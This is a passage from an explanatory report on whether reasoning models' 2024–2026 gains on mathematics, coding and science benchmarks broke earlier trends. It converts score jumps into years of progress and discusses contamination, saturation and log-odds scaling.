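# Reasoning-model gains of 2024–2025 on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks, measured against earlier trends

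## What are reasoning models, and which tests recorded their gains?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first public ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Over the following year, reasoning models greatly raised the best scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science. It is harder to tell whether scores rose faster than before, because several of the tests were too new to have a record of the earlier trend.

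Every language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a large body of text. To make a chat model such as GPT-4, developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Such a model can show its steps, but it tends to write them straight through without going back, so an early mistake usually remains at the end. Reasoning models go through another stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, some procedure grades them, and training makes whatever led to good grades more likely. Contest mathematics and programming are convenient for this because a computer can grade the answers.

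OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, says that the model learned in this way to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and drop an approach that isn't working. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how o3, the successor to o1, would write a slow brute-force program alongside its fast one and compare the outputs, though nobody had programmed it to do this. Three years before o1, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported that the models of the day were less accurate when they wrote out a full solution before answering.

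Developers could also increase a reasoning model's thinking time. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more computation spent on each question. A reasoning model's score therefore depends on how much computation it uses to answer, and OpenAI ran o1 at the maximum setting unless it stated otherwise. Its comparisons of o1 with GPT-4o show what each model could do with very different amounts of computation.

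### From GPT-4 to the models of late 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks model releases and test results, dates GPT-4 to 14 March 2023 and GPT-4o to 13 May 2024. GPT-4o is the chat model that OpenAI used as the comparison for o1. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December. It announced o3 that month but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Other developers had released reasoning models by then, including DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. The leading public models of late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The last entry in Epoch's list of record-setting non-reasoning models is GPT-4.5, from February 2025.

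The size of these gains bears on a long-running disagreement about how AI develops. Some people expect the best results to keep improving at roughly the same rate even as methods change, so that last year's record is a fair guide to next year's and there is time to prepare. Others expect jumps, where one new idea brings several years of progress at once and precautions built around the previous models are suddenly out of date. Reasoning models look like such a jump because a single change in training arrived on a known date, but earlier records came from new ideas too, and a trend line fitted to those records already includes their effect. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from model size alone and estimated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reach 40% on their test. They called that impractical and concluded that the field needed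 new algorithms. People who expect jumps can count whatever beat that extrapolation as one, while those who expect continuity will reply that it failed because it left out new algorithms, which turn up regularly. It is more useful to ask whether the gains after September 2024 were large compared with those from earlier methods, and converting the gains into years of progress allows that comparison.

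### Six tests and their ages

MATH, a test published by Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, 5,000 of them reserved for testing. In one problem, Tom owns six marbles, three of them yellow and indistinguishable and the others red, green and blue, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose (the answer is seven). The model puts its final answer in a box, and a program checks whether it exactly matches the answer key, allowing for different ways of writing the same number. On a sample of 20 problems, human scores ranged from 40%, for a student who disliked mathematics, to 90%, for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

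By September 2024 OpenAI judged that MATH no longer distinguished between the best models and turned to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which strong American students have sat since 1983. According to its organiser, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), each paper lasts three hours and has 15 questions, each worth one point and answered with a whole number from 0 to 999. New papers appear every year, so "AIME 2024" and "AIME 2025" are different tests. On a single paper, one question changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

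FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI, is much harder. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns the answer. A correct answer scores one point and an incorrect one scores zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and the fourth as research-level mathematics.

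The usual benchmark for competitive programming is Codeforces, a website that has hosted live contests since 2009. Contestants write programs that must pass a set of tests within time and memory limits, and their ratings rise or fall depending on how they do against other rated contestants. OpenAI estimated its models' ratings by simulating contests from December 2023 and 2024. It used the full test suites, allowed ten submissions per problem, and calculated the rating the results would have earned.

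SWE-bench is closer to a programmer's ordinary work. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) built it from 2,294 bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given a report or request and the whole codebase, and writes a change. It succeeds only if the project's own tests, which are hidden from the model, then pass, including at least one that failed before. Most later scores refer to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked for fairness. OpenAI released this set on 13 August 2024 in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

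The science test is GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions from a larger set called GPQA. The full set has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts who have or are close to a doctorate in the field score 65% on it, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a UK government library of test code. A typical question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would let an observer tell them apart. The score is the share of questions the model gets right, and guessing among the four options earns about 25%. MLCommons' *GPQA Diamond*, an entry in an industry consortium's catalogue of scientific benchmarks, dates the test to 20 November 2023.

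| Test | First appeared | Age when o1-preview came out |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 1983, new papers every year | 41 years as an exam; about 7 months for the 2024 papers |
| Codeforces | 2009, new contests all year | 15 years as a human contest |
| MATH | March 2021 | 3½ years |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 11 months |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 10 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 30 days |
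| FrontierMath | November 2024 | not yet published |

Of these tests, only MATH has several years of earlier model scores on one fixed set of questions. At the end of 2023, GPQA was six weeks old and SWE-bench was less than three months old, so neither had nearly enough history to estimate a yearly rate of improvement. AIME and Codeforces are older, but most of their past results come from human contestants.

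All six tests score only the final result, not the reasoning behind it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that a right answer can come from memory, pattern-matching or a lucky shortcut, so even a very hard test of this kind may not measure mathematical reasoning. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the chat models' scores. It distorts a comparison over time only if the share of right answers reached in these ways has changed.

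### What a score means

The simplest score uses one attempt per question, and papers often write it as pass@1. With majority voting, the model answers the same question many times and its most common answer counts. "Best of many" can mean either that some procedure picks one of the answers or that the test gives credit if any attempt succeeds, which is more generous. On AIME 2024, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt, 83% with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000. On GPQA Diamond, a majority vote among 64 answers added less than one percentage point.

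In programming contests, a model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it is allowed. OpenAI entered a specially tuned version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal line. AlphaCode, an earlier contest system, generated up to a million candidate programs per problem before choosing ten to submit. Comparing its results with a single attempt from a later model would therefore give a misleading measure of the progress between them.

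A frontier score is the best score any model had reached on a benchmark by a given date. It never falls, and one very expensive run can set it. It also depends on whether scores are dated by announcement or by release. o3's scores date from December 2024 by announcement but from April 2025 by release, a difference of four months in a period of little more than a year.

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a perfect solver could get. Wrong answer keys and faulty tests push it below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentions. If none of the 82 tasks could be solved on its merits, the ceiling was about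 84%. A benchmark's developers may have little idea of its ceiling in advance. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be conservative. The corrected edition of June 2026, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42%.

A test is saturated when the top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models, as has happened with GPQA Diamond. On 1 September 2026, the top three models in the *GPQA Diamond* ranking by Vals AI, an independent evaluator, were within 0.75 points of each other, or about one and a half of the 198 questions. Vals AI had by then stopped running the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, along with many other text-only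 tests in science, mathematics and coding.

There is no agreed cut-off for calling a benchmark saturated. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) used 80% accuracy, which models had passed on 27 of its 52 benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) divided the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by its standard error to get R, then computed exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leaders' scores converge. It counted 0.7 or more as high saturation and found it in 29 of 60 benchmarks. That threshold is rather low, because the default formula treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. On a 198-question test, a leader at 95% and a fifth model at 90% would produce a result of about 0.77.

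The index also picks up tests on which the leading models have similar, low scores, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. A new type of model can widen the gaps between scores again on a stagnant test (they give reasoning models as an example), but a saturated test leaves no room for this. Deveci and Ataman noticed that companies tend to report a benchmark less often, or drop it, once their models score highly on it, so the published scores can stop just as gains level off.

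Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to showing students the exam beforehand. Given a fragment of one SWE-bench Verified task, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original programmer's fix. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. For one of those, its reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes that the hidden tests required but the task description omitted. Contamination can therefore raise a model's score above the ceiling that would limit an uncontaminated model, and a score near that ceiling may combine the two effects in unknown proportions.

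The tests differ in how easily models could have seen their problems in training. MATH, past AIME papers and the SWE-bench projects are on the open internet. Epoch has published only twelve FrontierMath problems, although OpenAI has access to more of the set. For Codeforces, OpenAI used contests held after its models' training data ended. This guards against memorised solutions, but models with later training data need a newer set of contests.

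## How is a jump in a score converted into years of progress?

Dividing a gain in the best score by the amount that score had been rising each year converts the gain into years of progress at the earlier rate. A gain of 20 percentage points equals ten years of progress on a test where the best score had been rising by two points a year, but only one year where it had been rising by 20. AI Impacts, a research group, used this approach to look for abrupt progress in technologies ranging from ships to superconductors, because it wanted to know how likely an abrupt jump in AI was.

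The calculation in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts with choosing the stretch of earlier records that best represents the trend, and working out its average yearly rate. Dividing the new gain by that rate gives the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce it. The last step is to subtract the years that actually passed:

years of progress = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years between the two records

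AI Impacts gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a 95-year discontinuity. Because of this subtraction, a trend that stalls for a century and then catches up in a single step produces a discontinuity of zero years.

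### Choosing the earlier trend

Choosing the trend takes the most judgement. AI Impacts' researchers assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data very clearly followed some other curve, and they decided case by case where the current trend began. They then calculated the average rate between the trend's first and last points, without fitting a line through the points in between.

The number of years can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The Great Eastern, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, put it around 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the Royal Navy's ships, which she used as a stand-in for ships in general, had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Against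 that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

AI Impacts required only two earlier points to measure a discontinuity. A line fits any two points perfectly, so they give no idea of how much the records normally scatter. A researcher therefore also judged whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from a well-established trend, and AI Impacts called those that passed "robust". The label rests on one person's judgement rather than a statistical test, but it keeps a lucky point at the end of a short, noisy series from counting as a historic break.

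AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends and lists 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. It classes those of up to a hundred years as moderate and the other 39 as large. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. One was the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Chess program ratings had no ten-year discontinuity between 1984 and 2018, and Grace found them so smooth that she noticed a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend.

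Another of the ten events was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but that progress didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. Similarly, if a test gives no credit for partly correct work, a model might get steadily better at the individual steps before it can finish many whole problems, and its score would then rise suddenly. A jump in the score is therefore weak evidence of an equally sudden jump in the underlying ability.

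The ten-year threshold is of little use for AI benchmarks. If the record on a test is 50% and has been rising by ten points a year, even an immediate jump to 100%, the maximum, would equal only five years of progress. For the tests on which reasoning models made their gains, the number of years is more informative than whether it exceeds ten.

### Level shifts and slope changes

A record score can get ahead of its old trend in two ways. In a level shift, it jumps once and then keeps rising at the old rate. In a slope change, the yearly rate goes up and stays up, with or without a jump. The table shows an invented test on which the record rose five points a year until year 3.

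| Year | Old trend continues | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 35% | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| 6 | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| 8 | 55% | 70% | 80% |

With the level shift, the score rises 20 points in year 4. That is four years' worth of gains in one year, so the formula gives three years of progress, and it gives zero from then on. With the slope change, the ten-point gain in year 4 gives one year of progress, and year 5 adds another if it is still measured against the old rate. AI Impacts recalculated the rate at every new point, which would cut the figure for year 5 to half a year. It also treated two discontinuities in a row as a sign of a faster mode of growth and started a new trend at the third point. By year 6, ten points a year is the normal rate and the formula gives zero.

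In year 6 both records are at 60%, three years ahead of the old trend. The method registers the level shift as one large jump, but it splits the slope change into small gains and then makes them part of the baseline, even though the slope change makes more difference from year 6 on.

The number of years a jump represents depends on the trend it is measured against, as the land speed record shows. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports that the record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars took over in the 1960s, and then briefly rose by 164 miles per hour a year. Measured against one straight line through the whole history, no record was more than ten years ahead. When the paper splits the history into several trends, it finds four discontinuities of between 12 and 25 years.

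Jumps in a trend and changes in its rate of progress often occur together. Grace found fairly sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts jumped in 1987 by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and its rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, so it is important to examine the records that follow the first reasoning models as well as the jump itself.

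Public-health researchers have a standard way of estimating both changes at once, known as interrupted time series regression. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate it with hospital admissions before and after Italy's smoking ban. With t as the time since the event, and X as 0 before it and 1 after it, the equation for a test score would be:

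score = a + b·t + c·X + d·t·X

Here b is the old yearly rate, c is the level shift and d is the slope change. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise deciding which kind of change to expect before looking at the results, because choosing the best fit afterwards makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect. They also warn that other events around the same date can affect the results. Developers changed more than one thing about their models after September 2024, so even a clear break in a trend wouldn't prove that reasoning training caused all of it.

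The bigger difficulty is having too few records. The equation needs at least two points on each side of the event, and van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024), in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, collected rules of thumb that recommend between six and twelve. They applied the method to the mathematics scores of more than 42,000 Dutch pupils before and after the school closures of 2020. The basic equation showed learning slowing down by 7.3 points per unit of time. When they added a term to allow for pupils learning less as they get older, the estimate became a speed-up of 24.8. A likely reason is that there were only three test dates after the first closure. In their simulations, having more pupils helped to detect a sudden step, but detecting a change of slope depended on having more dates. A benchmark with thousands of questions but only four records has the same problem.

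### From percentages to odds

Percentage points are an awkward unit for progress because each point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* points out that cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AlexNet was the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-labelling contest with 16.4% of its answers wrong, when no other team had got below 25%. Its win was worth three years of progress on the raw error rate, four on the logarithm of the error rate, and six on its reciprocal. Only two earlier contests had been held, which was too little data to tell which scale was right.

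The log-odds scale treats the top and bottom of the range alike. It replaces a score p, written as a fraction, with

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The part in brackets is the odds, or the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds are 1 at a score of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. Going from 50% to 75% triples the odds, and so does going from 75% to 90%. Both gains are therefore about 1.10 on the log-odds scale, although the first is 25 percentage points and the second is 15.

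The number of years depends on whether scores are measured in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose a record climbed from 50% to 75% over two years and then reached 90% six months later. In percentage points, the old rate was 12.5 a year, so the new gain equals 1.2 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the six months it took leaves 0.7 years of extra progress. In log-odds, the new gain equals two years of progress at the old rate, which leaves 1.5 extra years.

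Log-odds suit test scores because the scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They barely move while a test is too hard, climb quickly through the middle, and flatten near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score as an S-curve in α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the test's scores respond to capability. The log-odds of the score then equals α(C − D), so it rises in a straight line with capability. Since α varies between tests, a step of 1.10 may not represent the same improvement on MATH as on GPQA Diamond. Dividing the step by the earlier yearly rate on the same test cancels α, which is a good reason to compare tests in years.

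This conversion assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues admit isn't true. Steady progress on the log-odds scale isn't guaranteed either. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) used the same scale for 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks from before the era of chat models, and found that improvements tended to get smaller with each new record. Whether this slows progress over time depends on how quickly new records are set.

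Multiple-choice tests need a correction, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. If c is the score from pure guessing, the corrected formula, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, derives from the theory of exam questions, is

corrected log-odds = ln((p − c) / (1 − p))

On GPQA Diamond, the guessing level c is 0.25. The correction matters most for low scores. A rise from 30% to 40% is a gain of 0.44 in log-odds without the correction and 1.25 with it, while a rise from 75% to 90% only goes from 1.10 to 1.18. If a test's early scores were close to guessing, the correction raises the earlier rate of progress by more than the later gain, so the later gain converts to fewer years. The corrected log-odds are undefined for scores at or below the guessing level.

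A similar correction could be made at the top of the scale to account for wrong answer keys. Epoch AI does this in its index by rescaling scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. But when scores are close to the ceiling, the result is very sensitive to the estimate of that ceiling. A score of 80% has log-odds of 1.39 if the ceiling is 100%, 2.08 if it is 90%, and 3.00 if it is 84%, the rough figure for SWE-bench Verified.

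### The calculation for each test

For every test, the gain starts from the best score published before o1-preview came out. The subtracted time starts on the date of that score. The earlier rate comes from one of two baselines:

- The pre-2024 baseline is the average yearly rate between the first and last frontier scores published up to 31 December 2023. It takes priority wherever a test has at least two such scores, since it keeps any speed-up during 2024 out of the yardstick.
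- The pre-o1 baseline runs up to the release of o1-preview. It serves for tests that are too young for the pre-2024 baseline, and it is usually the weaker of the two, because a few months of records have to stand in for a yearly rate.

This report measures jumps in percentage scores in both percentage points and log-odds. It corrects GPQA Diamond scores for guessing and leaves the ceiling at 100%. Where the two results differ widely, the size of the jump depends as much on the choice of scale as on the models. Codeforces ratings have no maximum, so they stay in rating points.

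If a test has fewer than two frontier scores from before o1-preview, the entry is "no trend available", however large the later gain. FrontierMath gets this entry because it is newer than o1-preview.

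## How large was the jump in competition mathematics?

On MATH, o1's gain equalled between one and two years of progress at the earlier rate, and the record had already risen by a similar amount in 2022. The gain on AIME was larger, but AIME has no earlier trend to compare it with. The International Mathematical Olympiad also lacks an earlier trend, and its AI scores come from very different kinds of systems.

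### MATH, from 7% to 95%

When Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH in March 2021, their best model solved 6.9% of the problems. It was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, first trained on a large collection of mathematics exercises. GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger, solved only 5.2% when given a few worked examples.

The published record on MATH was still 6.9% in June 2022, when *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva. Minerva was PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter general language model, trained further on web pages and research papers full of mathematics. Without that training, PaLM scored 8.8%. Minerva scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem and 50.3% with a majority vote among 64 attempts. The paper also reported 19.1% for OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already available.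 Some of the apparent leap to Minerva had therefore happened before anyone published a score that showed it.

GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. In the o1 announcement, OpenAI reported single-attempt MATH scores of 60.3% for GPT-4o, 85.5% for o1-preview and 94.8% for o1. It gave no majority-vote scores for these models, so Minerva's majority-vote score of 50.3% cannot be compared with theirs, and the conversion into years has to use single-attempt scores throughout.

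From March 2021 to June 2022, the single-attempt record rose by 26.7 points in 15 months, or 21.4 points a year. On the log-odds scale it went from −2.60 to −0.68, a rate of 1.54 a year. GPT-4o's score has log-odds of 0.42 and o1's has 2.90. The two models are four months apart, counting from GPT-4o's release to the announcement of o1, so the gain converts as follows:

percentage points: (94.8 − 60.3) ÷ 21.4 − 0.33 = 1.3 years

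log-odds: (2.90 − 0.42) ÷ 1.54 − 0.33 = 1.3 years

The close agreement is a coincidence. For o1-preview, the model people could use in September 2024, the same calculation gives 0.8 years in percentage points and 0.5 years in log-odds.

Both ends of this calculation are uncertain. The baseline stops at Minerva, a year and a half before the end of 2023. A straight line from Minerva's score to GPT-4o's gives about 54.5% for the end of that year. If the baseline ends at that figure instead, the earlier rate falls to 17.3 points a year, or 1.01 in log-odds, and o1's gain is larger relative to that rate.

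The starting score is also doubtful, but it probably errs in the opposite direction. OpenAI's view that MATH no longer separated the best models suggests that some model, or GPT-4o itself under different test conditions, had already scored well above the starting score of 60.3%. The table shows the result if the true record was 75%, a figure chosen only for illustration. It also shows the effect of mixing scoring methods by including Minerva's majority-vote score in the baseline.

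| Assumption | Years, in percentage points | Years, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline ends at Minerva, previous record 60.3% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Baseline extended to the end of 2023 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Baseline ends at Minerva, previous record 75% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Minerva's majority vote used in the baseline | 0.7 | 0.9 |

None of these is a large number of years, but the jump could still be a break from the earlier trend. One way to check is to extend that trend to September 2024. A line through the scores of the first models and Minerva reaches 82% in percentage points and 94% in log-odds, so the log-odds projection almost exactly matches o1's score. The slower baseline, extended to the end of 2023, reaches only 67% or 72%, well below o1's score.

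The better argument for continuity is Minerva's gain over PaLM. Further training on mathematics raised PaLM's score by 24.8 points, and o1-preview scored 25.2 points higher than GPT-4o. In log-odds, Minerva's gain was larger, at 1.66 against 1.36. The full o1 gained more, at 2.49, but earlier progress had also been uneven. The best score did not change for 15 months and then rose almost fivefold. A jump equal to one or two years of progress is within the scatter of such a trend, so the gain on MATH is best classed as a continuation.

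Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reached a compatible result with more data. He fitted a straight line and two kinds of S-shaped curve to nine record scores on MATH, taken from a collection of models running to the end of 2025. The straight line did best on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. This is only mild support, because he didn't try a line with a jump or a bend in September 2024, and his scores come from company reports that may use different scoring methods. He also found that scores rose by 34 points a year across models in general, not only record-holders. At that rate, o1's gain would equal 0.7 years of progress, but the fit includes the reasoning models, so it can't serve as a baseline for judging them.

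MATH scores cannot be used to distinguish a one-time jump at o1 from a lasting increase in the rate of progress, because o1 left only 5.2 points to gain. That is less than three months' progress at the pre-2023 rate, and some of those points may reflect errors in the answer key.

### AIME, where the earlier trend is missing

AIME problems are harder than most in MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues took some of MATH's problems from past AIME exams and note that these are often at the highest of its five difficulty levels. A chat model that could solve most of MATH could therefore still fail nearly everything on AIME, as GPT-4o did. The scores below are OpenAI's for the 2024 exams.

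| Model | One attempt | Majority vote of 64 | Chosen from 1,000 by a scoring function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | not given |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | not given |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

The announcement's main text gives GPT-4o's score as 12%, which matches neither of its scores in the results table, but the discrepancy is small compared with the gain. With one attempt, o1 solved nearly ten more questions out of 15 than GPT-4o did, far more than variation in exam difficulty could explain.

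Letting a model try more often doesn't explain the gain either. Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, less than a third of what o1-preview scored with a single attempt. Voting helps only if the right answer turns up more often than any particular wrong one, which evidently didn't happen for GPT-4o on most of these problems. Voting added 12 points for o1-preview, which produced the right answer often enough on many questions for a vote to select it.

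The comparison includes only one frontier score from before o1-preview, GPT-4o's, so the entry for AIME is "no trend available". The earlier rise would have been steepest if GPT-4, released 14 months before GPT-4o, had scored zero on the same papers. Scores would then have risen by about eight percentage points a year, and at that rate o1's gain of 65.1 points would have taken 7.8 years.

The jump could be far smaller in log-odds. If GPT-4 would have scored 5%, the gain is worth 5.5 years, but if it would have scored 1%, the gain is worth only 1.4 years. Those two hypothetical scores differ by less than one question on a 15-question paper. When early scores are this close to zero, tiny differences between them imply very different rates of progress in log-odds, while almost any later rise looks enormous on the percentage scale.

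A rough alternative is to apply MATH's rates of improvement to AIME. The single-attempt gain in log-odds was 3.34 on AIME and 2.49 on MATH, so AIME's gain was about a third larger, though it was nearly twice as large in points. At MATH's two earlier rates, a gain of 3.34 would take 1.8 or 3.0 years. This assumes that scores on both tests are equally sensitive to a model's ability, which nobody has shown, so these estimates cannot replace a real baseline. Still, the two gains could reflect the same improvement despite their different sizes in points, because AIME scores started near the bottom of the scale while MATH scores were nearing the top.

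We can't tell from these scores whether AIME results broke from their earlier trend, even setting aside the separate concern that models had seen some of the problems. Later AIME exams won't help much because top models now score at or near the maximum. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 100% on AIME 2026 and GPT-5.4 had scored 99.17%, equivalent to one wrong answer in 120 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*).

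### The Olympiad, from silver to a perfect score

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. It has six problems, each worth seven points. Contestants have to write complete proofs, which human graders check for gaps, so a lucky guess at the final answer earns much less than it would on AIME.

The first medal-level AI result at the International Mathematical Olympiad came in July 2024, before o1-preview. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four problems and scored 28 of the 42 points. According to The Decoder, gold started at 29 points, which 58 of the 609 human contestants reached. AlphaProof combined a language model with the reinforcement learning method behind DeepMind's chess and Go programs. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each step (Hubert, Mehta and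 colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). So the score that has to serve as the baseline for the period before reasoning models was already partly a product of reinforcement learning.

A year later, a special version of Google's Gemini model scored 35, enough for gold. It solved five of the six problems perfectly, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental reasoning model, according to Dawn (2025), and five human contestants got full marks.

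In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at the maths Olympiad. Chen (2026) reports that RedNote, also known as Xiaohongshu, got its score with dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in its family (*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei announced full marks for its system Celia, and that seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

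The three best scores, 28, 35 and 42, rise by exactly seven points a year, but this is weak evidence that progress was steady, with no jump. Seven points is one problem, so the trend is one more problem solved each year, from a new set of six whose difficulty varies. If the sixth problem in 2025 had been slightly easier, the scores would not have formed a straight line.

The tasks also changed. In 2024 experts translated the problems into formal language for DeepMind's systems, which then ran for two to three days. In 2025, as Luong and Lockhart explain, Gemini read the official problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. The seven-point gain therefore greatly understates the improvement. But DeepMind gave the model high-quality solutions to other problems and general hints on how to approach the Olympiad.

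Official involvement varied too. In 2025 the IMO's coordinators graded Gemini's proofs by the same criteria as the students' but confirmed only the answers and didn't examine the system that produced them. In 2026 companies received the problems after the students had finished, and the companies had to submit their solutions within a set time. The Standard quotes Xiaohongshu as saying that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention.

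The choice of which systems to count makes an even bigger difference. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on newly set competition problems and found that they scored below 40% on the 2025 Olympiad, which is less than 17 points. The laboratories' special systems scored 35 that year. In 2026 Deedy Das, an investor, ran that year's problems through four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. A series that went from the *MathArena* models to those in Das's test would show a rise of more than 25 points in one year, while the series of best scores shows a rise of seven. Das's test was informal and had no official grading, so its results are not comparable to the medal results, but lenient marking would not easily explain so wide a gap.

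Cheaper models had also improved. Cline, which makes a coding tool, reports in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* that it ran eight models on the 2026 IMO problems and had the proofs graded by people who didn't know which model wrote them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, at a cost of 12 cents.

In two years, AI systems went from just missing gold at the Olympiad to full marks, with far less help. The scores cannot be used to tell whether reasoning models sped this up, because only the 28 points of 2024 come from before o1-preview. The Olympiad therefore also gets the entry "no trend available". A perfect score has no finite value in log-odds, and no later system can beat it.

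## How much of the mathematics gain holds on problems the models had not seen?

Most of o1's gain on AIME holds on problems it could not have seen. On the 2025 papers, which students sat about two months after the full o1 came out, it beat GPT-4o by 70 percentage points, compared with 65 on the 2024 papers. But in spring 2025, reasoning models that got most AIME answers right scored almost no points on the US olympiad, where graders mark the whole proof. Models did not get high scores there until 2026.

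### How leaked problems can look like a jump

Contamination raises a score because the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. If it can solve a fraction s of the problems and has memorised a fraction m of the rest, then

score = s + m(1 − s)

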